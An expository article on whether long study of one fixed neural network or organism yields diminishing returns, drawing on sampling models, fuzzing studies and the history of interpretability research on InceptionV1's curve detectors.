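# Diminishing returns from long study of one fixed neural network or organism

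## Fixed targets of study and how their yield is measured

A fixed target is a system that stays the same while researchers study it. A trained neural network is the clearest case, because anyone who downloads its saved weights ten years later gets exactly the same object. A laboratory species is fixed in a looser sense. Individual animals die, but the species changes so slowly that biologists working in different decades can treat their results as being about the same thing. A target's yield is the knowledge gained from one more unit of research effort. Because the target has a finite number of parts, its yield should eventually fall. When that happens, and whether it has happened yet even for a small network or a small worm, are empirical questions.

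Whether long study of one fixed network yields less over time matters to a current argument about AI. Some people hope that a pause in AI development would let research catch up on existing models, while others expect such research to stop producing new findings once no new models arrive. Both positions rest on a guess about how much researchers can keep learning from the same models. The best available evidence comes from a few older, smaller networks that researchers have studied for years and from one worm that biologists have studied for decades.

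### Four long-studied targets

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described InceptionV1, a 22-layer network that set a new standard for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The paper's layer-by-layer counts add up to about 6.8 million parameters, and researchers today can read every one.

GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is the smallest of the text-predicting models OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI has published all the weights of the finished model, but no saved copies from earlier in its training.

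In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a suite of 16 language models with a common design and training procedure, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each model they published the training data and 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different moments in training, for a total of 2,464 frozen networks.

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm one millimetre long. Its hermaphrodite form has exactly 302 neurons, and in 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and their co-workers published the map of their connections. According to Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, the map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions onto muscle and 600 electrical junctions, which is nearly every connection the animal has.

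The worm is a model organism, a species that many laboratories study. Research on neural networks has no agreed equivalent, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues noted in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They want an open network that takes little compute to run and is representative of many others, and whose training other people can repeat from several random starting points. GPT-2 meets only some of these conditions.

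### The parts and the tools

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. It starts from a complete list of the network's weights, much as work on the worm starts from a complete list of its synapses, but neither list explains behaviour by itself.

An artificial neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. In InceptionV1, it passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each to a different orientation. Their weights show how they work. A curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through a five-by-five grid of weights, and the positive weights in the grid form a curve. Simpler detectors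 for the opposite orientation connect through negative weights, so they inhibit it. The curve detector, its inputs and the weights between them are an example of a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour.

A feature is a recognisable property of the input as the network represents it. In the easy case, such as the curve at a given angle here, the feature has its own neuron. In general, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the values its neurons take on a given input), so it is a weighted combination of many neurons. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its part of the image and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature no longer has its own neuron and is spread across several neurons that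 mostly detect dogs.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. This works fairly well for the network when the features, such as cars and dogs, seldom occur in the same place, but it makes the network harder for researchers to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the connection stands for 25 possible relations at once.

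The most popular tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with a wide middle layer that learns to reproduce another network's activations while keeping most of its middle units at zero. Ideally, each middle unit then stands for one feature. Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that researchers had missed when examining individual neurons. Some of these filled gaps in the known family of curve detectors.

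Language models also have attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a passage and "Marie" appears again later, a head can copy "Curie" to the position of the second "Marie", making "Curie" the likely next word.

Researchers use ablation to find out what depends on a component, either removing its output or replacing it with another value. In an example of replacement from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "the capital of France is", swaps in one internal value from a run on "the capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Biologists have also used ablation on the worm. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston killed a handful of its cells with a laser, and the animal lost its sensitivity to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair.

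Researchers knew which cells to kill from the connectome, the map of all connections between the neurons of a nervous system. In the worm, touch cells in the tail connect to the circuit for forward movement and touch cells in the head to the circuit for backward movement, so the worm retreats from a touch at either end. The electron micrographs used to make the map do not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, whereas every weight in an artificial neural network has a sign showing which it does.

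### Four measures of yield

The simplest measure of yield is the number of new findings per unit of effort. This is easy to count but also easy to inflate, because a count of papers includes mistaken findings. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they list several convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false.

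Coverage is the share of a system's parts or behaviour that has a tested explanation, so it depends on what is counted as the whole. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons. If its features outnumber its neurons, as superposition implies, then explaining 5,000 neurons well would cover half of the network when counted by neurons but a much smaller share when counted by features.

A third measure is accuracy of prediction. Sharkey and colleagues treat it as part of understanding a network, since knowledge of the network's mechanisms should let one predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. For a circuit, the usual version of this measure is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Olah and colleagues ran a demanding test of this sort on their account of curve detectors by setting the weights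 of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, using only their own explanation. The resulting circuit behaved much like the original.

Transfer is the extent to which a finding about one system holds in others. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in three vision networks besides InceptionV1, though they called their evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if features mostly did not recur, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Five years later, Sharkey and colleagues still regarded transfer as a somewhat open question, partly because the vast majority of the work had been on three families of models.

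These measures can diverge widely. Suppose a researcher publishes a careful article every month, each explaining a family of ten neurons in InceptionV1. After eight years there would be 96 articles, all reporting real findings, but nine tenths of the network would remain unexplained. Gorton's result is somewhat similar. The new curve detectors were a discovery, but they added little to coverage because they belonged to a family that researchers already understood better than almost anything else in the network.

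A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also produce a long list of features and still represent the model poorly. When researchers replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the model performs worse, and the size of the drop indicates how much the SAE has missed. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-2 small in which performance fell by 10% with SAEs trained on data for one task, and by 40% with SAEs trained on the full range of text. In the much larger GPT-4, substituting the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million units, each a candidate feature, reduced performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

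The worm's wiring diagram has been nearly complete since 1986. It was enough to explain the worm's response to touch, but not most of its other behaviour. Emmons reports that the diagram revealed no clear circuits in the nerve ring, the closest thing the worm has to a brain. The neurons there connect so densely that a path of a few steps leads from any one of them to nearly any other.

Prediction and transfer are probably better guides to whether further study is worth the effort than coverage or the number of findings. Anyone can add to a list of findings, and coverage depends on how one divides the system up. But a prediction about an untried input can turn out to be wrong, and so can a claim that the next network will contain the same circuit.

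### Three explanations of a falling output

Papers on a long-studied target may become rare for different reasons. There may be little left to find, or much may remain that current tools can't detect. Researchers may also have moved to a newer or better-funded system, even though further study of the old one would still produce findings. The number of papers declines in all three cases, but whether it makes sense to continue depends on the cause.

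A yield curve can go flat while much remains to be found, as happened with the worm. Emmons writes that after 1986, 26 years passed before new studies of the same kind became possible, so a chart of the worm's wiring diagrams would have been flat for all that time. The first map had taken 15 years of mostly manual tracing, and the effort had put everyone off. When computers became powerful enough, Emmons and his colleagues finished the wiring of the male tail in about two years, working largely from existing electron micrographs. The male's mating circuits nearly doubled the number of synapses in the nervous system. This case also shows that the explanations for a flat curve are not independent, since the limits of the tools had driven the researchers away.

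The most direct way to tell whether the target or the tool is exhausted is to try a new tool on the same target. If findings reappear, as they did when Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, the target was not exhausted. If the new tool finds nothing, the evidence is weaker, because that tool may also be inadequate. Researchers can check this by compiling a simple program into the weights of a network and testing whether the tool recovers it. If it doesn't, its failure to find anything in an old network is little reason to think that no mechanisms are left to find there.

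Checking whether findings have declined because researchers left requires counting effort as well as output. If total findings fall by half while findings per researcher hold steady, then probably people have left and the target is as productive as before. But those who stay may be the most skilled or the most stubborn, and those who leave may have judged correctly that the easy results were gone. So it also helps to know why they left and whether newcomers still find things at the old rate.

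The cleanest test would be to apply the same tool, with the same amount of effort, to a heavily studied network and to a similar one that nobody has examined. If the heavily studied network yielded much less, that would suggest little is left to find in it. If work on both stalled at the same depth, the limit would more likely lie in the tool. Model suites make this comparison easier because their members differ in few respects and researchers have studied some of them far more than others.

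## Mathematical models of diminishing returns to discovery

An ecologist who traps insects in one forest catches the common species within days and can keep catching new rare ones for years. Statisticians describe this with a sampling model, which is also the simplest model of long study of a fixed neural network or organism. For a network, the model assumes a finite collection of mechanisms and treats each study as a random draw that finds one of them.

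### The sampling model

Let pᵢ be the chance that any one study turns up mechanism i. One study misses the mechanism with probability 1 − pᵢ, and t independent studies all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵗ. Adding up over all the mechanisms, the expected number found after t studies is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵗ].

For the next study to find something new, it must turn up some mechanism that every earlier study missed. The chance of that is

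Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ.

To get from findings to coverage, the model needs one more assumption, which is that pᵢ is also the mechanism's share of the network's behaviour. This would be true if each study picked a piece of behaviour at random and traced it to the mechanism responsible. A new find then adds pᵢ to the explained share, so the next study can expect to add

Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a network has 10 common mechanisms, each with p = 0.05, and 1,000 rare ones, each with p = 0.0005. Each group produces half of the behaviour.

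| Studies so far | Mechanisms found (of 1,010) | Share of behaviour explained | Chance that the next find is new | Share of behaviour the next study newly explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.0253 |
| 10 | 9 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.0152 |
| 100 | 59 | 52% | 0.48 | 0.00039 |
| 1,000 | 404 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.00015 |
| 5,000 | 928 | 96% | 0.04 | 0.00002 |

After 100 studies, nearly half of new studies still find something new, but the share of the network's behaviour that each study newly explains has fallen about 65-fold. By then researchers have found almost all the common mechanisms, and a rare mechanism explains only a hundredth as much as a common one. Someone counting papers would therefore think the network was still productive, even though researchers' ability to explain its behaviour was barely improving.

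The 65-fold fall depends heavily on the assumption that the easiest mechanisms to find are also the most important. If ease and importance were unrelated, the newly explained share would fall only as fast as the chance of novelty, so it would roughly halve over the first 100 studies. Real networks are probably somewhere in between. Researchers have more chances to notice a mechanism that is active all the time, but familiar things, such as curves and cars, are also easier to notice.

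Real studies also differ from random draws because researchers read each other's papers and mostly avoid repeating earlier work. Researchers should therefore find new mechanisms faster than the model predicts, at least while they know where to look.

### Estimating what is left

Nobody knows the pᵢ of a real network, but researchers can still estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed this method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

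If the observations are independent, any of them is equally likely to have come last. The last one was new only if no other observation in the sample is of the same kind. The fraction of observations that are the only one of their kind is therefore a good estimate of how often the latest draws have been finding something new. In the illustration, 100 studies would find about 48 mechanisms exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.48, the same as in the table.

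Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied ecologists' estimators to software testing, where the target is fixed. He used a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. He treated each input as a trapped animal and each path it took through the program as a species. After running a popular fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, he found that the estimators had reasonably low bias and high precision, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly by what earlier ones had uncovered. Researchers choose projects in a similar way, so the result is mildly encouraging for using these estimators on research, though a fuzzer makes millions of draws and a research field perhaps hundreds.

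The bigger obstacle is that the estimate needs a record of repeats, and journals seldom publish papers that only report a known mechanism again. If 60 papers on a network each described a different mechanism, all 60 would count as seen once, and the formula would give a 100% chance that the next finding would be new, however few mechanisms were left to find. To use Good–Turing properly, researchers would have to sample pieces of behaviour at random, trace each with the same method and log every result, including repeats. They would also need a rule for deciding when two findings are the same mechanism, which is hard when a mechanism can be spread over many neurons.

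An easier check is to have two teams search independently and compare their lists. If each team lists 100 mechanisms and only five appear on both lists, each team has missed at least 95. If 99 appear on both, their methods can probably find little more.

A good estimate of the chance of novelty gives little information about how many mechanisms remain. If the rare half of the behaviour in the illustration came from a million mechanisms instead of 1,000, the chance of novelty after 100 studies would be 0.50 instead of 0.48, a difference too small to detect with any realistic sample. Böhme therefore distinguishes sample coverage, the chance that the next input belongs to a species already seen, from species coverage, the proportion of all species found. He cites an estimate of 8.7 million species on Earth, of which biologists have described only 14% after two centuries.

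### Logarithmic returns

Real mechanisms are unlikely to fall into two groups by difficulty. If their difficulty varies smoothly from very easy to very hard, the yield may follow what Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the law of logarithmic returns. Under this law, total benefit grows with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling of resources adds the same benefit.

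His argument assumes that a field contains many separate problems, that they vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable. It also assumes that no single discovery is far more valuable than the others. Suppose there are ten problems that take a month each, ten that take ten months and ten that take a hundred. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend 10 months on the first group, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third. Each group yields about the same benefit but takes ten times as long as the one before.

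Researchers don't really know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also considers two extremes, one where they know everything and always take the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost, and one where they know nothing and work on all the problems at once. Returns are roughly logarithmic in both cases over the middle of the range. One of his examples has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. As total investment rises from 200 to 1,000 units, the rate of return falls to about a quarter of its earlier level if researchers work on all the problems at once, compared with a fifth under a logarithmic law.

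The best evidence that fixed targets behave this way also comes from fuzzing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested almost 300 open-source programs and used the same formula for the expected number of finds as the sampling model above. The number of additional discoveries rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines, so each further discovery required multiplying the number of machines by about the same factor. By contrast, twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time.

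They simulated the extra machines by speeding up the clock on ordinary runs, which is reasonable for random search. Their choice of programs matters more here. For the largest set, they left out programs that crashed or stopped yielding discoveries within the first few minutes. They also removed the starting inputs supplied with the remaining programs, because with those inputs discovery often all but stopped soon after a run began. The logarithmic rule therefore described programs with plenty left for the tool to find, while some other programs had little or nothing left that it could find.

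A logarithm grows without limit, but a network with 1,010 mechanisms can't yield more than 1,010 of them. Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic law to fail both early and late in a field's life, with returns higher than logarithmic at the start and lower at the end. In the illustration, once only the rare mechanisms remain, the chance that a study finds a new one halves with about every 1,400 further studies. Under logarithmic returns, it would halve only when the total number of studies doubled, which takes more studies each time.

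Another way to apply the law to a single network is to treat "explain GPT-2 small" as one problem of unknown difficulty, like building an economical fusion reactor, one of the examples at the start of Cotton-Barratt's series. If we can't say within a factor of a thousand how much work the problem needs, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of solving it. The expected return is again logarithmic, but this time because of our ignorance of the network rather than anything about its mechanisms, so it would be a poor guide for someone who knew more.

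### Rising effort in whole fields

According to Cotton-Barratt's summary, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher derived the logarithmic law in *Scientific Progress* (1978) from the observation that first-rate discoveries had come at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. American spending on research and development grew by about 10% a year after the Second World War, doubling roughly every seven years. If first-rate discoveries kept a constant pace through that growth, each one cost twice as much as one made seven years earlier.

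Rescher attributed diminishing returns to the limits of instruments. Scientists use up what their present equipment can reveal, and the next discoveries need more powerful and more expensive equipment. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* tested his law on publication data from 19th-century mathematics and physics and confirmed it except in the disciplines' early phases, where a square-root rule fitted better. Under a square-root rule, four times the effort brings twice the total results, so returns diminish much more slowly than under Rescher's law. Research on the insides of neural networks is young enough that it may still be in an early phase.

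Economists have measured similar diminishing returns in industry. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s, so by this measure each researcher is less than an eighteenth as productive. They also found rising effort and falling productivity across other industries, products and firms.

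This result depends on treating every doubling as an equal amount of progress. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to this. Chip density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips more than 30 million times as dense. The latest doubling added far more density than the first, so it is hardly surprising that it took more people. If one counted components instead of doublings, productivity would have risen sharply. The choice of unit also affects any claim about falling yield from studying a network. Going from explaining 90% of its behaviour to 95% can be measured as a gain of five percentage points or as a halving of what remains unexplained.

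All of this work is about whole fields or industries rather than a single object. Chip designers build a new chip every generation, and scientists can turn to new species, materials or questions when old ones stop yielding results. Cotton-Barratt notes that in practice more work on a field tends to increase the number of questions people are studying. A frozen network, by contrast, gets no new parts to study. If yields fall even in fields that can change targets, they should fall further for one fixed target, provided that the tools stay the same.

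### When the instrument changes

The sampling model so far has assumed that every mechanism can be found. We can account for an instrument's limits by multiplying each pᵢ by dᵢ, the chance that the instrument detects mechanism i when a study encounters it. If dᵢ is zero, further study with that instrument will never find mechanism i.

Suppose the first tool could detect only 110 of the same 1,010 mechanisms: the 10 common ones and 100 of the rare ones. After 5,000 studies, researchers would have found about 102 of these 110. Only 0.4% of new studies would find anything new, so there would seem to be little left to discover, even though mechanisms the tool could not detect produced 45% of the network's behaviour. The Good–Turing estimate would not include those mechanisms, because it covers only what the same tool would find next. If a new tool then made the other 900 mechanisms detectable,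 the chance of a study finding something new would rise from 0.4% to about 45%.

Coverage would hardly recover, however, because all 900 mechanisms are rare. The new tool's first study would explain less than 1% as much new behaviour as the very first study of the network did. If the old tool had instead missed five of the ten common mechanisms, the new tool's first study would explain about as much new behaviour as the very first study did. So when a new tool such as the sparse autoencoder leads to new findings again, we can't judge from their number alone how much the old tool had missed.

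Software testers know this effect well. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes running a sophisticated fuzzer for millions of rounds until a product seems clean. The next day, someone finds many new bugs with five lines of Python. The paper concludes that the chance of finding a bug depends more on the fuzzer than on the product. If so, twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year. The new fuzzer in this example costs almost nothing, unlike the expensive equipment in Rescher's account.

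The Microsoft post also gives a reason not to extrapolate a yield curve too far. If a product has one group of easily found bugs and an equally large group of very rare ones, the early curve looks the same as it would without the rare group. An analyst would predict half the true total and couldn't notice the mistake without much more testing.

### Interactions between parts

A list of mechanisms is finite, but the mechanisms also interact. The 1,010 mechanisms in the illustration form about 510,000 pairs and 171 million triples. A team testing 1,000 pairs a year would need about five centuries to test every pair. There are even more possible circuits, because a circuit can be any subset of a network's connections. A hundred connections have about 10³⁰ subsets, and GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections between its components. Nobody could test every subset, so a finite network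 can be inexhaustible in practice.

Most combinations probably do nothing interesting, and one general rule can cover many of them, as the method for long multiplication covers every pair of numbers. If a network's interactions follow a few such rules, research on them could end fairly soon, even though the list of combinations would never run out. If each interaction is a special case, researchers could keep publishing findings indefinitely without getting much better at predicting what the network will do with an input they haven't tried.

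### What the case histories can check

The models make different predictions about the later years of work on a target. Under the sampling model, late findings should concern narrow pieces of behaviour, and the share of behaviour explained should level off well before the number of papers does. This prediction would be wrong if researchers found a mechanism that mattered for much of what a long-studied network does, using tools that had been available all along.

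Logarithmic returns imply that each doubling of total effort adds the same number of findings. If 10 researcher-years had gone into a network, the next 10 should add as many findings as the 20 after that. If the target is running out of things to find, each doubling should add fewer. Few fields keep good enough records of effort to fit a curve, but a large departure from the logarithmic pattern should be visible. Bloom and colleagues' measure of productivity also needs records of effort.

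Rescher's account predicts that bursts of discovery follow new instruments and that each instrument costs more than the last. The worm's wiring diagrams are evidence against the second prediction, since computers made the map of the male tail far quicker to produce than the original map. For neural networks, the dates and costs of new tools are easy to find, so researchers can check whether findings became more frequent after each tool appeared and whether the new findings explained much behaviour or only rare cases.

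If a network or organism keeps yielding discoveries because its parts interact, papers about it should shift over time from single parts to combinations of parts. Better predictions on untried inputs over the same period would show that researchers are finding general rules rather than collecting special cases.

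## Findings from InceptionV1, a vision network of 2014

In 2020 and 2021, a group of researchers tried to explain InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. They stopped with most of the network unexplained, and serious work did not resume until 2024, when Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to it. The dates of this gap are fairly clear, so we can compare what the old tools and the new one found in the same network.

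### The neuron-by-neuron survey

The early work relied mainly on feature visualisation. A researcher picks a neuron and has a computer adjust an image, step by step, until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the response, so the method gives evidence about causes rather than correlations. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert described it in 2017 in the online journal *Distill*. Their article already discussed the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, so researchers knew about this problem years before it stopped their work.

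In March 2020, Olah and colleagues started the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in *Distill*. They thought InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons were few enough for a group to go through one by one. The thread reached nine articles, and its public chat channel grew from over 300 members to over 600 between two of them.

One of the first articles surveyed the network's first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the total. It sorted most of these neurons into families whose members detect the same thing in different orientations or colours. The first layer mostly detects edges and colour contrasts. By the fifth, neurons detect curves, circles, object boundaries and very small heads.

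Researchers had explained far less than 10% of InceptionV1 by 2021. They studied a few families of neurons for months but spent only a few minutes on many neurons. Some families were just convenient groupings, and some neurons didn't fit into any family.

Some of the well-explained families were ones researchers would not have guessed, such as high-low frequency detectors. These respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit for dog heads through four later layers. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and later neurons combine the two to respond to a head facing either way.

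### The evidence for curve detectors

The most thorough work in the thread was *Curve Detectors* (2020), a study of ten neurons in the fifth layer, mixed3b. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to spend a week on these neurons but spent months.

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the computer for making varied images. Because a neuron's strongest response may not be typical of its behaviour, they also looked at how neuron 379 responded to patches of ordinary photographs. It fired on 11% of the patches. Many of the photographs with the strongest responses showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, they multiplied the activity of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight into neuron 379, then made a picture of the result. The picture showed which parts of a photograph had raised or lowered the response, and the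 curves were responsible.

Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's responses, into those with a good curve, an imperfect curve, no curve, or a curve facing another way. His labels matched the strength of the neuron's responses well. After looking at hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and couldn't tell faint curves from illusions. Pictures of the neuron's inputs revealed a curve in some images he had labelled as having none.

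Good and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's activity, weighted by the strength of the response. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They may be right, but 45% is a large share to attribute to error in one of the best-studied neurons in the network.

The researchers drew artificial curves so that they could vary the angle and radius, which photographs aren't labelled with. Responses reached 24 standard deviations above average. The researchers plotted each neuron's response against the angle of the curve, a plot borrowed from neuroscience called a tuning curve. Each neuron responded most strongly at one angle, and as the curve rotated away from it, that neuron's response fell and the next neuron's rose. Changing the colour made little difference. Sharp corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners.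 The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

The remaining evidence came from the weights, including those set by hand in the handmade circuit. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues tested the handmade detectors and the originals on artificial curves, and the two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations.

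The researchers arranged the ten tuning curves around a circle and found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They thought this was partly because the network also had "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

Returns diminished quickly even within this one family. Cammarata and colleagues write that they understood the basics at first glance and then worked for months on the details. If every ten neurons took three months, one team would need 250 years for the whole network. The researchers didn't consider this a serious obstacle, because in their experience they could usually identify a family's main function from a quick look.

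### Why the work stalled

A quick look is much less useful for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, and studying its connections for longer doesn't separate its meanings either. In the first article of the thread, Olah and colleagues called such neurons a major challenge. They hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" the network into one whose neurons each had a single meaning, but nobody in the thread did.

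The difficulty was worse in later layers, where more neurons have mixed meanings. The researchers could study some circuits there, such as the one for dog heads, but they couldn't extend the approach to most of the network. Interest was also shifting to language models, so the limits of the tools were probably not the only reason the work stalled.

In one of the thread's last articles, published in 2021, Chelsea Voss and colleagues avoided the difficulty by studying where neurons are rather than explaining each one. After its third layer, InceptionV1 divides each layer into parallel branches that process the image through windows of different sizes. Voss and colleagues reported that neurons with similar functions tend to gather in the same branch, which they called branch specialisation. The curve detectors, for instance, are mostly in the branch of mixed3b with a five-by-five window.

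Sparse autoencoders, the tool that restarted the work, are based on an idea older than InceptionV1. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained an algorithm to describe natural images using only a few active units at a time, and its units came to resemble edge-detecting cells in the brain's visual cortex. Sparse autoencoders apply the same principle to a network's activations. By 2023, researchers were using them to extract features from language models, and a year later they applied them to InceptionV1. The stall therefore ended when researchers adapted a known method, which is cheaper than the new equipment one would expect from Rescher's account of diminishing returns.

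### Sparse autoencoders on the early layers

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, re-examined the five layers that the Circuits thread had surveyed. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each image of the network's training set, and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) until they had processed 5 billion activations. Most positions produce only weak activity, often because they show background, so Gorton sampled strongly active positions more often to save compute.

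The copy of InceptionV1 in a popular software library differed slightly from the original in one type of operation, which changed the network's behaviour significantly. Gorton found the difference by comparing the two and corrected it. Researchers who study a fixed network therefore need to check that they are all running the same version.

The 2020 survey could not categorise neuron 44 in the second layer, conv2d1. The SAE split its activity into several easily described features, including brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrasts and a kind of edge detector. It also split a mixed3b neuron that responds to boundaries with fur on one side into a detector for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur.

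Gorton then tested curve detectors with the same kind of artificial curves and tuning plots as in 2020. Some of the SAE's features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them.

Neuron 359 in layer mixed3b, a double-curve detector, split mainly into three features. Two were single-curve detectors with different orientations, and the third was another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties for having many active features. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature's maximum response fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a stronger penalty also changes which features an SAE tends to learn.

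Gorton described the paper as a very early report and did not try to show systematically that its examples were typical. The paper illustrates one interpretable feature from each layer, plus the cases above. These examples show that the SAEs found things that neuron-by-neuron work had missed, but not what proportion of the SAEs' features are interpretable.

Gorton had also trained the SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b on only one branch of each layer to save more computing, assuming that a feature would usually stay within the branch whose window suited it best. Gorton later trained an SAE on all the branches of mixed3b and found that this assumption was largely wrong. Even the feature most specific to the five-by-five branch had only about 80% of its weight there, and many features were probably spread across branches. The original curve detectors remain valid, and curve detectors were disproportionately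 common among the features concentrated in the five-by-five branch. But SAEs trained on one branch must have missed features visible only when the branches are combined.

### The middle layers

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, and trained SAEs on whole layers rather than single branches. These SAEs keep exactly 32 units active at once, which reduces the number of units that never activate. Each SAE was trained on about a billion activations.

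In several layers, features represented mainly by the five-by-five branch related to animals. In mixed4b and mixed4c, many of these features responded to animals on one side of the picture or facing one way, while those in mixed4d and mixed4e were more specific to species. Colour features in mixed4d were concentrated in the one-by-one branch. Bozoukov also traced a small circuit from detectors for left-facing and right-facing animals to a detector for animal faces, and from there to features for white fluffy dogs and dogs' legs.

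Olah and colleagues had already described left-facing and right-facing dog-head detectors in 2020, although Bozoukov could look for such detectors among features instead of picking out the few neurons with clear meanings. Bozoukov also uses "specialisation" loosely, counting the animal-face feature as specialised in the five-by-five branch even though only about 40% of it comes from neurons there.

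Like Gorton, Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full classification. The paper ends by recommending automated methods for describing features. This is sensible because these five layers alone would produce far more features than anyone could examine by hand.

### The curve detectors as a single structure

The description of the curve detectors changed again in 2026. Orientation varies continuously around a circle, so any division of it into separate detectors is somewhat arbitrary. Ten neurons divide it coarsely, and an SAE with more units can divide it more finely. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Nick Cammarata, used a tool that groups units into blocks. The tool limits how many blocks are active at once but lets the values inside an active block vary freely, so one block can represent a range of related features.

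A single block responded to curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues concluded that the neurons and the SAE features had each captured part of one continuous structure. As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's activity traces a closed loop. They split this loop into components that complete one, two and three cycles per rotation, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation.

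The second component can't distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees. This explains why some curve detectors in earlier layers also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Researchers noticed these responses in 2020 and called them "echoes", but had no explanation as neat as this one.

A test on artificial data gives some independent support for preferring blocks to separate features. Fel and colleagues mixed known shapes, such as circles and spheres, into the data, and their block-based tools recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE. But they built the data from such shapes, so the test favours tools designed to find them. Enough components that repeat around a circle can also describe almost any pattern, so Fel and colleagues compared the curve block with a random baseline.

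This result makes it harder to count the discoveries of 2024. Gorton found additional curve detectors, but if Fel and colleagues are right, they are all parts of one structure, which a larger SAE could have split into even more pieces. Both results improved understanding, although the first raised the number of known curve detectors and the second, in a sense, reduced it to one.

Fel and colleagues chose InceptionV1's curve detectors because earlier research had established what a good tool should find there. Years of study had made the network useful for testing new tools, a benefit that wouldn't appear in a count of new findings about it.

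### Which kinds of yield recovered

Researchers began making new findings again almost as soon as someone applied the new tool, though few people have worked on the network since. Gorton and Bozoukov each wrote a short paper alone, whereas the Circuits thread had a team of researchers and engineers. Findings per researcher may therefore have recovered more fully than the total number of papers. If so, studying the network was still productive when most people stopped.

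It is much harder to argue that the research has succeeded in explaining most of the network. No one has published an estimate of how much of InceptionV1 now has a tested explanation, and the new tools have given researchers more to explain. Gorton's SAE for mixed3b had eight times as many units as the branch had neurons. The main gain is that researchers can now study the middle and late layers, much of which they previously could not.

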